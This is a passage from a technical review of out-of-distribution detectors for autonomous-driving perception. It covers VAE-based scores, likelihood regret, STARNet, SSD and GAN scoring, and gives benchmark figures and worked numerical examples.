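Scoring five selected variables instead of all 30 raised the F1 of an ordinary VAE (β = 1.0) by ten points, so most of that gain came from the selection rather than from β. The larger β mainly improved the minimum sensitivity, but it is unclear exactly what that figure measures because the paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall. The swap does not affect F1. The researchers also set the alarm parameters by hand after several trial runs, so these results are for a tuned detector on a handful of short drives.

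The detector took 74 milliseconds per frame, barely keeping up with the camera, which delivered a frame every 77 milliseconds. A detector based on VAE reconstruction error was faster, at 53 milliseconds, but used 3.6 GB of memory compared with 2.5 GB. Both took about 13 frames, or one second, to respond to a change.

The study also compares its method with a pair of reconstruction VAEs, one trained on variations in rain and the other on variations in brightness. The pair raised an alarm on the new road, but the researchers counted it as false because neither rain nor brightness was the cause. The pair's precision there, about 1%, is therefore a poor measure of detection. The researchers' own method identified the cause with a precision of only 46%.

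The main weakness is that the variables are poorly disentangled. The best mutual information gap in the search was 0.0018 on a scale that goes up to 1, so for a typical feature the top two variables were almost equally informative. The selected variables also overlap. Variable 25, chosen for brightness, ranked second for rain, and variable 2, chosen for rain, was also on the brightness list. The system still identified the right cause in the test drives, perhaps because it only had to distinguish two features. With ten features, the overlap would probably cause mistakes.

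The method also needs training scenes in which one labelled feature changes while the rest stay the same. CARLA can supply these, but road recordings rarely do. When the researchers tried nuImages, a set of real street images, the labels were coarse and the sequences had gaps. They could run only one test, with 30 normal images and 70 in which either traffic or pedestrians were missing. The detector flagged 65 of the 70 and missed the first five because of its delay. The mutual information gap was lower still, at 0.0006.

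Feng and colleagues, who share an author with the β-VAE study, also reimplemented its detector. The detector's best AUROC on any Synthia test was 0.810, and its AUROC on artificial rain was below 0.5. When they trained the same network on a different data set, one of the most informative latent variables was no longer in that group. An engineer would therefore have to select the variables again after every retraining.

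### A bound on the error rate

Prashant and Easwaran (2022), in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, try to bound how often a latent-space detector will be wrong, which a good result on a few test drives cannot establish. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee has the form "with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε", where the user chooses the confidence. Their method uses a VAE's encoding to measure image features and sets limits on their values. It then draws samples from the latent distribution, counts how often they break the limits, and derives the bound on the detection error from that count. They checked the guarantee on images from CARLA.

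A simpler textbook case shows how sampling can support such a statement. If a detector's true error rate were above 5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 90 independent trials would be below 0.95⁹⁰, or about 1%. So after 90 trials without an error, we can say with 99% confidence that the rate is at most 5%.

The reasoning holds only if the trials resemble the cases the detector will meet later. An engineer can arrange this for normal driving by collecting new drives under the same conditions. It is much harder for OOD images, because no sample can represent every strange thing that may appear on a road. The trials must also be independent, and successive camera frames are not. A bound checked in CARLA is good evidence about the kinds of shift the tester simulated, but not a limit on errors in real traffic.

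### Giving the VAE motion instead of pictures

Feng and colleagues argue that much of what a VAE learns from camera images is irrelevant to safety. For example, the different buildings in a new city will affect a score based on pixels. They therefore replaced the image with optical flow, which records how far and in which direction each part of the picture moves between two frames. Distant buildings hardly move, so they barely show up in the flow, while a car cutting in from the side produces a large, distinct patch of motion.

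The VAE takes six consecutive flow fields, computed from seven frames. At 50 km/h and 25 frames per second, the car travels about 3.3 metres over these frames. One encoder handles horizontal motion and another handles vertical motion, each with 12 latent variables. The OOD score is the sum of the two encoders' KL divergences from the prior.

On three Synthia tests, covering two kinds of rain and a set of dangerous movements such as crashes and sudden braking, the AUROC was between 0.980 and 0.992, compared with at most 0.791 for the reconstruction detector. On nuScenes, the reconstruction detector did better on rain, with 0.871 against 0.834. The nuScenes training set was small and included night scenes and fast turns, which may have made unusual motion harder to detect.

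The flow detector's advantage was greatest when the researchers trained on one data set and tested on the other. Its AUROC fell by at most 0.064, while the reconstruction and β-VAE detectors scored around or below 0.5 in six of eight such tests. This robustness matters more than a few points of AUROC on familiar streets for a car that must work in a city where nobody collected training data.

Despite a high AUROC, the detector raised many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the dangerous movements, precision was only 0.483. This was partly because the prior, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, was far too wide for the flow values, most of which are close to zero. When the researchers used a narrower prior fitted to the training flow, and replaced the KL divergence with a distance that stays stable for narrow curves, precision rose to 0.826.

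Fog barely changed the flow in the researchers' examples, so the flow detector keeps working in fog but cannot warn of it. They suggest running the entropy-corrected reconstruction score alongside it for poor visibility. The detector may also miss a stationary object that looks unusual, because the object moves through the picture just as a familiar one in the same place would.

On a desktop computer, each result takes a manageable 7.6 milliseconds. To run the detector on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, the researchers had to add an accelerator chip, use one flow field instead of six and store the network's numbers at lower numerical precision. That version took 58 milliseconds. When they trained on nuScenes and tested on Synthia's dangerous movements, using one flow field instead of six lowered detection precision from 0.792 to 0.372.

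### Tying the score to the driving task

A warning is most useful when it concerns the part of the image that the car's decision depends on. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*, using a small remote-controlled car that learned to predict collisions in one building and was then tested in another. They trained a VAE on images from the first building and scored each new image by its negative log likelihood, which is closely related to reconstruction error. The scores for the two buildings overlapped considerably.

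The researchers then used each method to determine when the car should stop and request help. With thresholds that left the car driving itself half the time, the likelihood score prevented 23.6% of crashes and the collision predictor prevented 85.3%. Stopping at random half the time would prevent roughly 50%, so the likelihood score was worse than chance. One possible reason, which the researchers did not test, is that a wall fills most of the camera image when the car is about to hit it, and a plain wall is easy to reconstruct. Combining the likelihood score with the collision predictor did worse than using the predictor alone.

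A better use of the VAE is to redraw each image many times with different latent values and give every version to the collision predictor. The decoder has only learned to produce images like those in the training set, so it tends to redraw a new corridor with familiar floor and wall colours while keeping the doors and obstacles. If the predicted time to a collision is short, or varies a lot between versions, the car asks for help. An odd ceiling colour doesn't affect that decision, because every version leads to the same prediction.

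Redrawing brought modest gains when the car drove itself half the time, raising the share of crashes averted from 85.3% to 87.5% for the basic predictor and from 89.6% to 91.4% for the best one, a group of separately trained networks. At 90% autonomy, it made almost no difference to the basic predictor and slightly worsened the best one. The method is also dangerous if the VAE redraws an unfamiliar obstacle as empty floor in every version, because the predictor will then predict a clear path with high confidence. However, in a simulated test with traffic cones, which were absent from training, uncertainty rose when a cone came into view.

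Hornauer and colleagues connect the score to the task differently, by using a network already trained to estimate depth from a camera image. They keep its encoder fixed and train a new decoder to rebuild the image from the encoder's features. The OOD score is again the reconstruction error, here the absolute error of the worst colour channel, averaged over all pixels. Because the encoder learned to estimate depth rather than copy images, its features leave out some of what the decoder would need to rebuild an unfamiliar scene.

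The new score averaged an AUROC of 0.96 with one depth network and 0.98 with the other, far above the 0.52 and 0.35 that ordinary autoencoders averaged on the same three OOD sets. Indian roads were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.893 for the weaker network. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the German images, that detector missed a quarter of the Indian ones. The warnings were relevant to depth estimation, at least for the computer-generated scenes, where the average relative depth error was 0.305, compared with 0.090 on German roads.

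Training the decoder leaves the depth network unchanged, so the method is attractive for a car that already has one. But the decoder rebuilt the outlines of OOD scenes correctly and got mainly the colours wrong, so the score may rise with a new camera setting or an evening sky and stay low for a strange object in familiar colours. The error is also averaged over the whole image, so a small object can have little effect on it, as with a VAE. Results also varied with the depth network. For networks trained on indoor scenes, the AUROC for detecting outdoor scenes was 0.932 with a large recent model and 0.748 with an older one.

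Some recent work drops the reconstruction and scores a driving network's features directly. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the monitor compresses the driving model's internal features to 128 numbers, models their distribution in the training data with several dozen bell curves, and gives a high score to any scene that is improbable under that distribution. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* provides some support for this approach. In tests with three kinds of weather and four kinds of deliberate attack on the images, detectors based on distance in feature space were the most consistent top performers, followed closely by those based on probability density. Reconstruction-based detectors varied more from test to test and were less reliable under attacks and complex changes.

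## Likelihood regret

A VAE is a generative model, which learns the probability distribution of its training data and can produce new examples from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that detecting unfamiliar images by their low likelihood under such a model can fail badly. They trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Glow then gave higher likelihoods to images from SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, than to CIFAR-10 images.

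The researchers measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a more likely image. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Glow therefore gave a typical house number a probability density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image, although it had trained on CIFAR-10.

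VAEs and PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, also gave unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than images like those they were trained on. Models trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) did the same with handwritten digits (MNIST). Averaging five separately trained Glow models did not help. The error occurred in only one direction, since a model trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

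### Proposed explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to the spread of pixel values. SVHN has roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variation, so its values cluster closer to that average. A bell curve is highest at its centre, so points clustered there get a higher density on average than the more scattered points used to fit the curve. The researchers derived this result only for a simplified version of Glow, but when they made images greyer, which reduces the variation, the likelihood rose as predicted.

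When images have thousands of pixel values, a model may almost never sample from the region where its density is highest. Suppose a model draws 3,072 independent values from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log density of a point is a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is close to 3,072 for a random draw and 0 for the point whose values are all zero. The zero point therefore has a log density about 1,536 higher, yet practically no draw lands near it. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggest checking whether an input's likelihood is typical instead of whether it is high. Xiao and colleagues point out that this test requires a batch of images, not a single one. Successive camera frames could serve as a batch, but collecting them would delay detection.

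Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain why the unfamiliar images that get high likelihoods are the simple ones. Probability is density times volume. If a model puts one millionth of its probability into a region a billionth as large as the rest, the density there is a thousand times higher. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they occupy a very thin region like this. The researchers estimate how many directions of variation a model allows around an image, and accept the image as in-distribution only if both that number and the likelihood are high.

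Another explanation is the complexity of the image itself. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, tested a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 on many other data sets. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood and random noise the lowest. The likelihood kept rising as the researchers averaged the noise over larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. They measured complexity by compressing each image without loss, as in a PNG file, and counting the bits per pixel value. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9. File size alone would therefore detect unfamiliar images about as well as the model's likelihood does.

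Their corrected score subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the negative log likelihood:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

The compressor acts as a general-purpose model that is not fitted to the training set. The score is high when the trained model fits an image poorly compared with the compressor. With Glow, the correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. On CIFAR-100, which also contains pictures of everyday things, the AUROC rose less, from 0.582 to 0.736.

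The correction may not carry over to VAEs. Xiao and colleagues tried it on a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.912 on SVHN but only 0.032 on random noise. They explain that a VAE's likelihoods differ too little between data sets. Noise averaged 5.98 bits per dimension against 4.12 for CIFAR-10, and the much larger difference in compressed size reversed the order. But the figure of 5.98 looks wrong. Uniform noise with 256 possible values takes at least 8 bits per value on average to encode, and the same limit applies to a model's likelihood. The failure on noise may therefore come from an error in the experiment.

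In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) trained one VAE with several layers of latent variables on clothing and another on digits. The early layers of the two networks, which capture edges and other small details, produced closely related features, while the later layers differed. They conclude that unfamiliar images contain familiar details, and that these details dominate the likelihood. By the same reasoning, a cow in the road would add few unusual details, because its outline and hide consist of ordinary edges and textures.

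These explanations are compatible. Fog makes a street simpler in all these respects, so under any of them a model trained on clear streets could assign too high a likelihood to a foggy street.

### Computing the regret

Xiao and colleagues replaced the likelihood with a comparison between two fits of the same VAE to the same image. The first fit is the encoder's usual output, which comes from a network trained to do well on average. The second is the best description of this one image that the decoder can use. If the image is familiar, the encoder's output should already be close to the best, so there is little to gain. The procedure for one image is:

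1. Run the image through the trained VAE and compute its ELBO.
2. Hold the decoder fixed.
3. Starting from the encoder's output, adjust the mean and standard deviation of every latent variable in small steps that raise the ELBO for this image.
4. Compute the ELBO again and subtract the first value from it.

In symbols:

LR(x) = max over τ of ELBO(x; θ, τ) − ELBO(x; θ, τ₀(x))

Here θ stands for the decoder's weights, τ is a set of means and standard deviations, and τ₀(x) is the set that the trained encoder outputs for x. The name comes from online learning, where regret is how much worse a learner did than the best choice in hindsight.

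An example with invented numbers shows how this can correct the ranking:

| | ELBO from the encoder | ELBO after refitting | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar image | −1,250 | −1,190 | 60 |
| Familiar image | −1,400 | −1,392 | 8 |

The unfamiliar image has the higher ELBO both before and after refitting, so a likelihood threshold would flag the familiar image first. Regret ranks the two correctly because the encoder's output was far from the best fit for the unfamiliar image but close to it for the familiar one.

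In a second version, step 3 adjusts the encoder's weights instead of its output. The program must restore the original weights before the next image, or the encoder will gradually adapt to the images from the car's camera. Xiao and colleagues used 100 optimization steps for this version and 300 for the version that adjusts the means and standard deviations directly.

The published algorithm replaces the ELBO in the measurements before and after refitting with a tighter estimate based on K random draws of the latent values. As K grows, this estimate approaches the true log likelihood whatever the encoder outputs, so the two measurements would converge and the regret would shrink towards zero. Raising K to get a more accurate likelihood would therefore weaken the detector.

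### Benchmark results

In a first test with 1,000 images from each set, regret raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.161 to 0.876. Xiao and colleagues then compared several scores on more data sets, all using a VAE trained on CIFAR-10:

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Likelihood corrected for PNG size | Regret, encoder refitted | Regret, means and deviations refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
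| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.193 | 0.912 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| Photographs of scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.624 | 0.691 | 0.640 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.465 | 0.641 | 0.714 | 0.690 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.032 | 0.994 | 0.922 |
| Single colours | 0.258 | 1 | 0.974 | 0.924 |

Likelihood regret is the only score in this comparison that stays above 0.6 on every dataset. Refitting the encoder works slightly better than refitting only the encoder's output. The researchers suggest that refitting through the encoder keeps the latent values of familiar images from moving too far.

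The results on scenes and faces, 0.691 and 0.714, are more relevant to a car than those on digits or noise. Both sets are photographs with textures like those in the training images, and only their content is new, as when an unfamiliar object or street appears in front of a camera. To catch 80% of the faces, the detector would have to falsely flag 37% of ordinary images. None of these tests used road scenes, but Goyal and colleagues later tried likelihood regret on images from CARLA.

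The decoder has to stay fixed during refitting. When Xiao and colleagues refitted both the encoder and the decoder, the AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.195, almost the same as plain likelihood's 0.193. They attribute the drop to overfitting, since a decoder that is free to change can adapt to any single image. In the invented example, if refitting could raise both images to an ELBO of −200, the regrets would be 1,050 for the unfamiliar image and 1,200 for the familiar one. Each regret would then be a constant minus the original ELBO, so regret would rank images just as likelihood does.

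Overfitting during training also weakens the score. The AUROC on SVHN dropped to 0.814 when the VAE's layers had twice as many channels, and to 0.79 with four times as many. These larger VAEs fitted their training images too closely, so refitting also raised the likelihood of new in-distribution images. Varying β, the weight on the KL penalty, from 0.1 to 10 made little difference, and the AUROC on SVHN stayed between 0.835 and 0.875.

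### What regret measures

The ELBO falls short of log p(x) by the KL divergence from the latent distribution to the ideal one, p(z|x). Refitting changes the latent distribution but not log p(x), so log p(x) cancels when one ELBO is subtracted from the other:

LR(x) = KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q*(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

Here q is the encoder's output and q* is the refitted distribution. Regret therefore measures how far the encoder falls short of the best fit available to it, and contains no direct information about how probable the image is. If an encoder found the best fit for every image, the regret would always be zero and the detector could not distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

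Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, had already studied the same quantity, which they called the amortization gap. Their aim was to train better VAEs, not to detect unfamiliar images. The gap was well above zero even on training images, averaging 1.34 on handwritten digits, 4.22 on clothing and 37.47 on a simplified version of CIFAR-10. Giving the encoder more capacity reduced the gap on clothing to 3.09.

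A high regret can therefore mean that an image is hard to encode rather than unfamiliar. Cremer and colleagues compared separate VAEs trained on different data, so their figures do not prove that harder images get higher regrets within a single VAE. But the possibility is serious for driving, because a crowded junction is much harder to encode than an empty motorway. An engineer can check for this by plotting the regret of normal frames against their compressed size. If busy scenes have higher regrets, a single threshold will produce most of its false alarms in city traffic.

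The opposite error happens when the encoder represents an unfamiliar image well. This may explain why likelihood regret performs poorly on scenes and faces, since an encoder trained on varied photographs has learned to represent many kinds of texture. Training on more varied roads could worsen the problem by making the encoder better at representing unfamiliar images too.

Likelihood regret often works as a detector because training improves the encoder only on familiar images, so a poor encoding is indirect evidence that an image is unfamiliar. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, regret is a much better detector than likelihood. But regret can do worse where likelihood is already reliable. When Xiao and colleagues trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.982 and regret reached 0.924.

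### Cost, and scores that avoid refitting

Computing likelihood regret took just under 0.3 seconds per image in the original tests. A camera that delivers a frame every 50 milliseconds would produce six frames in that time, and a car at 50 km/h would travel about 4 metres. A detector that scored every sixth frame would keep up with the camera, but the test images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the driving images that Feng and colleagues gave their VAE had about 19 times as many pixels.

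Havtorn and colleagues object that refitting takes a lot of computation for large VAEs and prevents images from being processed in batches. Batching matters more for screening a large collection of recordings than for a car, where frames arrive one at a time. Their alternative uses a VAE with several layers of latent variables and computes the ELBO twice. The second time, it fills in the lower layers from what the higher layers predict instead of from the image. A large drop in the ELBO suggests that the image contains something the higher layers do not predict. In one example, as the VAE rebuilt a face from higher and higher layers, the person's sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared.

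This score reached an AUROC of 0.891 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN with the researchers' best model and 0.811 with a simpler one, compared with 0.875 for regret. For each test, the researchers reported the layer setting that gave the highest AUROC. This favours their method a little, because nobody can choose the setting that way for an unknown kind of image.

U. Chauhan and colleagues (2021), in *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, correct the likelihood itself. With some common decoder distributions, an image of mid-grey pixels gets a lower likelihood than a black or white one, even if the VAE reconstructs both perfectly. They therefore subtract the log likelihood that a perfect reconstruction would receive. The method needs only one pass through the VAE and ran 50 to 100 times faster than likelihood regret. An image that takes 0.3 seconds with regret would then take 3 to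 6 milliseconds, fast enough to keep up with a camera.

They also stretch the contrast of every image so that most of its pixel values fill the range from 0 to 1. This improved detection on their nine data sets, which include traffic signs and surveillance-camera pictures of cars. Stretching could be a mistake on the road, because low contrast is one of the main signs of fog and stretching removes part of it.

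Huang, He and Lui (2024), in *Rethinking Test-time Likelihood*, used the same VAE as Xiao and colleagues and also avoided refitting. They argue that evidence from the VAE's encoder and decoder can cancel out in the likelihood. For example, a strange image may have unusual latent values, but its likelihood can still look normal if the decoder rebuilds its textures well. Their method keeps the two sources of evidence separate and fits a second, simpler statistical model to them. They report better results than any other score based on a VAE.

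### STARNet

*STARNet* (Darabi, Tayebati and colleagues, 2023) adapts likelihood regret to small, low-power computers. The system monitors a car's sensors for faults and bad weather. The car's existing object-detection network turns LiDAR measurements into features, and a VAE learns the distribution of those features on clean recordings. Using these features instead of raw data makes the VAE's input much smaller and adds little computation.

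The other change is in how the refitting finds its direction. The original method computes a gradient, the slope of the ELBO with respect to each number being adjusted, by working backwards through the network. That normally requires floating-point arithmetic, which many cheap chips lack. STARNet instead uses simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which needs only the value of the ELBO at two points:

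1. Choose a random direction by assigning +1 or −1 to every number being adjusted.
2. Move all the numbers a small distance c in that direction and compute the ELBO.
3. Move them the same distance the opposite way and compute the ELBO again.
4. Divide the difference by 2c to estimate the slope, and take a step in whichever direction raises the ELBO.

Testing 100 numbers one at a time would take 200 evaluations, two for each, while SPSA takes two however many numbers there are. Each SPSA step is only a rough guess, though, so it may need more steps than the original method. Working backwards through a network takes only about twice as much computation as running it forwards, so SPSA's main benefit is probably lower memory and hardware requirements, not speed. Darabi and colleagues give no time per frame, so it is unclear whether STARNet can keep up with a sensor.

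They tested it on KITTI recordings with eight kinds of simulated fault or bad weather. The AUROCs for LiDAR alone were:

| Problem | STARNet | Original regret | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.429 |
| Snow | 0.836 | 0.808 | 0.361 |
| Rain | 0.906 | 0.914 | 0.425 |
| Motion blur | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.397 |
| Missing laser beams | 0.781 | 0.742 | 0.455 |
| Incomplete echoes | 0.739 | 0.738 | 0.384 |
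| Interference between sensors | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.418 |
| Crosstalk within the sensor | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.309 |

The approximation performs almost as well as the original overall, and better in snow, in motion blur and with missing beams. This is surprising, because it searches for the same best fit less precisely. Differences of a few hundredths may be chance, or a rougher search may happen to help. Detection is excellent for interference and crosstalk, but much weaker for fog and incomplete echoes.

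Adding camera images raised the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.916 in heavy snow but lowered it from 0.906 to 0.875 in heavy rain. The researchers' conclusion that combining the sensors improves detection therefore doesn't hold for the rain test. They also report that filtering out untrustworthy data improved object detection by about 10%, back to roughly the accuracy on clean data. If the filter discards frames, part of that gain comes from excluding hard frames from the score, and the car still needs another source of information during those frames.

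*Intelligent Sensing-to-Action for Robust Autonomy at the Edge* (2025), a later paper that describes the system, lists reducing false alarms and detecting gradual sensor wear as future work. Gradual wear is difficult to detect with any score computed separately for each frame, because no single frame differs much from the one before.

### Likelihood computed on features

Plain likelihood scored below 0.5 on all eight STARNet problems, even though the VAE received features rather than raw measurements. This seems to conflict with recent work that attributes the paradox to the use of pixels. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) used a diffusion model, which generates data by removing noise step by step, to compute the likelihood of features from networks already trained on images. Likelihood then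 performed as well as the best existing detectors.

The type of model cannot be the whole explanation, because diffusion models have the same weakness on pixels. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods from diffusion models. But Ding and colleagues limit their claim to sufficiently good estimates of the likelihood, which a small VAE may not provide. STARNet's features also differ because they come from a network that processes LiDAR points.

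Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the same idea with a diffusion model trained on the features of an image classifier. They also proved that likelihood is the best possible score if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Real unfamiliar inputs, such as the house numbers, are not spread evenly, so the proof does not guarantee good results on the road. An engineer with a network that already extracts features should first test plain likelihood on those features, because likelihood regret is worth computing only if plain likelihood fails there.

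## SSD and other methods described as generative

SSD (self-supervised outlier detection) uses a network trained without labels to turn each image into a list of numbers, called features. It scores an image by how far its features lie from those of the training images. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) proposed it because autoencoders and likelihood models, the usual detectors for unlabelled data, often did no better than chance on images.

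### Computing the score

1. Make two altered copies of each training image by randomly changing its geometry and colours.
2. Train a network to give the two copies of an image similar features, and copies of different images dissimilar ones.
3. Compute the features of all the training images, scale each list to length 1, and group the lists into clusters of similar images.
4. For each cluster, compute the mean and the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together.
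5. For a new image, compute the Mahalanobis distance to each cluster and keep the smallest.

Researchers call the second step contrastive learning. For copy i, whose partner is copy j, training lowers this quantity:

loss = −log [ exp(uᵢ·uⱼ/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(uᵢ·uₖ/τ) ]

Each u is the output of a small extra network placed on top of the features during training and removed afterwards. The product uᵢ·uⱼ is 1 if the two outputs are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The temperature τ, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. For example, a batch of two images contains four copies. If a copy has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to the other two, the loss is 0.34. If it is equally similar to all three, the loss is 1.10. The researchers used batches of 512 images, so the network had to pick out each copy's partner from 1,023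 other copies.

The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster:

score(x) = minₘ (z − μₘ)ᵀ Σₘ⁻¹ (z − μₘ)

Here z is the new image's features, and μₘ and Σₘ are the mean and covariance of cluster m. To see why the scaling matters, suppose there is one cluster with mean (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 5 for the first and 1 for the second.

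| | Features | Euclidean distance | Mahalanobis distance | SSD score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (6, 0) | 6 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| Image B | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 16 |

Euclidean distance ranks A as the more unusual image, although many training images lie as far out in that direction. Mahalanobis distance ranks B as more unusual, because hardly any training image has a second feature of 4. Sehwag and colleagues found the same problem with Euclidean distance in real features. The directions in which the training features varied most dominated the distance but were the least useful for recognising unfamiliar images.

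### Benchmark results

Sehwag and colleagues tested SSD on small images like those used in earlier work on likelihood. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but contains different kinds of objects. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that SSD misses when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | VAE, AUROC | SSD, AUROC | Missed by SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
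| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.024 | 0.996 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.528 | 0.906 | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.026 | 0.949 | 20.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.471 | 0.696 | 89.4% |

The VAE's average AUROC was 0.262 and SSD's was 0.887, but much of that gap comes from the images of house numbers, which the VAE scored as more familiar than nearly all the pictures it was trained on. The comparisons between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are closer to detecting an unfamiliar vehicle on an ordinary street. SSD is clearly better there too, but with an AUROC of 0.906 it still missed half of the unfamiliar images.

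In 56% of the comparisons, SSD beat a network trained with labels and scored by the same distance. More unlabelled data also helped. In one test, adding 10,000 images to a training set of 5,000 raised the AUROC from 0.947 to 0.994. This is an advantage for carmakers, who have plenty of unlabelled footage. However, contrastive training treats every other image in a batch as different, so it would separate the representations of two frames of the same street taken a moment apart. Engineers can avoid this by filling each batch with frames from different places and times.

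SSD can also use a few examples of a known type of out-of-distribution image. A variant subtracts an image's distance to those examples from its distance to the training data, so images that resemble the examples score higher. With five images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the AUROC in the hardest comparison rose from 0.696 to 0.783. CARLA could easily supply such examples for fog or darkness, but they would help little in detecting conditions that no one thought to simulate.

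### Is SSD generative?

Goyal and colleagues describe SSD as "based on generative modelling". The label is misleading because SSD cannot produce images and does not estimate their likelihood. Sehwag and colleagues present it as an alternative to generative models such as Glow and PixelCNN++.

The label fits in one narrow sense. A mean and a covariance matrix define a bell curve over the features, and with a single cluster,

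−2 log p(z) = score(x) + constant

Ranking images by SSD score therefore ranks them by how improbable their features are under that curve. One could sample new features from the curve, but SSD has no decoder to turn them into images.

Other papers classify SSD differently. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* cites the same 2021 comparison and calls it "self-supervised". *Experiments on Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving by Forward-Backward Style Transfers* (2022) divides camera-based detectors into generative, reconstructive and confidence-based groups, none of which fits SSD well.

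A VAE is a generative model, and likelihood regret uses one, so the 2021 comparison is not evidence that generative methods beat VAEs. In that comparison, pixel error did poorly as a score, while likelihood regret and SSD both did fairly well. SSD's success is evidence for measuring distance between learned features, but it gives no reason to expect a model that generates better images to be a better detector.

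### Where SSD is likely to fail

Sehwag and colleagues varied brightness and colour in the altered copies used to train SSD. This rewards the network for ignoring brightness, one of the main things that changes at dusk, and could make it miss such shifts. SSD still did fairly well on Goyal and colleagues' driving images, so its features must retain some information about the shifts tested there.

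The Mahalanobis scaling may explain why. If differences in brightness among the training images move one feature by a standard deviation of 0.01, a dark image that moves it by 0.05 is five standard deviations from the mean and gets a high score. The loss also applies to the output of the extra network, so the features fed into it can retain information that the output discards. An engineer can test this by training SSD with and without colour changes and comparing the two versions at several light levels in CARLA. Without colour changes, however, the network could match copies by their overall colour and learn little about what they show.

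Small objects are a more serious problem. Sehwag and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network that ends by averaging its features over the whole picture. An 800 by 600 image gives about 475 positions to average, and an object 30 pixels wide covers at most four of them, though its influence is somewhat larger because each position also reflects some of its surroundings. Cropping can make this worse, because if one copy contains the object and the other does not, training rewards the network for ignoring it. The published tests leave the size of the problem unclear, because most of their pictures show a single object or texture that fills the frame.

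Detectors that score each pixel avoid averaging across the image. Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026), in *AD4AD*, tested eight of them on AnoVox, a large synthetic set of driving scenes with anomalies, and concluded that such methods work well on roads. Pixel scores also show where the anomaly is, which a single score for the image cannot do.

The number of clusters also affects the scores. Suppose a feature is close to −5 in daytime images and close to 5 at night, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With one cluster, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 5.1, so an image at 0, unlike anything in the training set, scores 0, while a typical daytime image scores about 1. With two clusters, the image at 0 scores 25.

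Sehwag and colleagues nevertheless got their best results with one cluster, which they used in their main experiments. More clusters helped with features from the network's earlier layers but hurt with features from the last layers, which worked best overall. A single cluster may not suit driving data that fall into distinct groups, such as day and night or city and motorway. However, splitting the data into many clusters can leave too few images in each. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, and a cluster with fewer images than that does not give a reliable covariance matrix. Near-duplicate frames make the shortage worse.

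### GAN-based detectors

A generative adversarial network (GAN) does produce images, using a generator trained against a discriminator that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Each network's task changes whenever the other improves. This makes training unstable, and the generator may end up producing only a few kinds of scene. A detector built on the GAN would then classify the missing kinds as out-of-distribution, even if they were common in the training data.

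One early way to score an image x was to search for the latent values z whose generated image G(z) comes closest to it:

score(x) = min over z of ‖x − G(z)‖²

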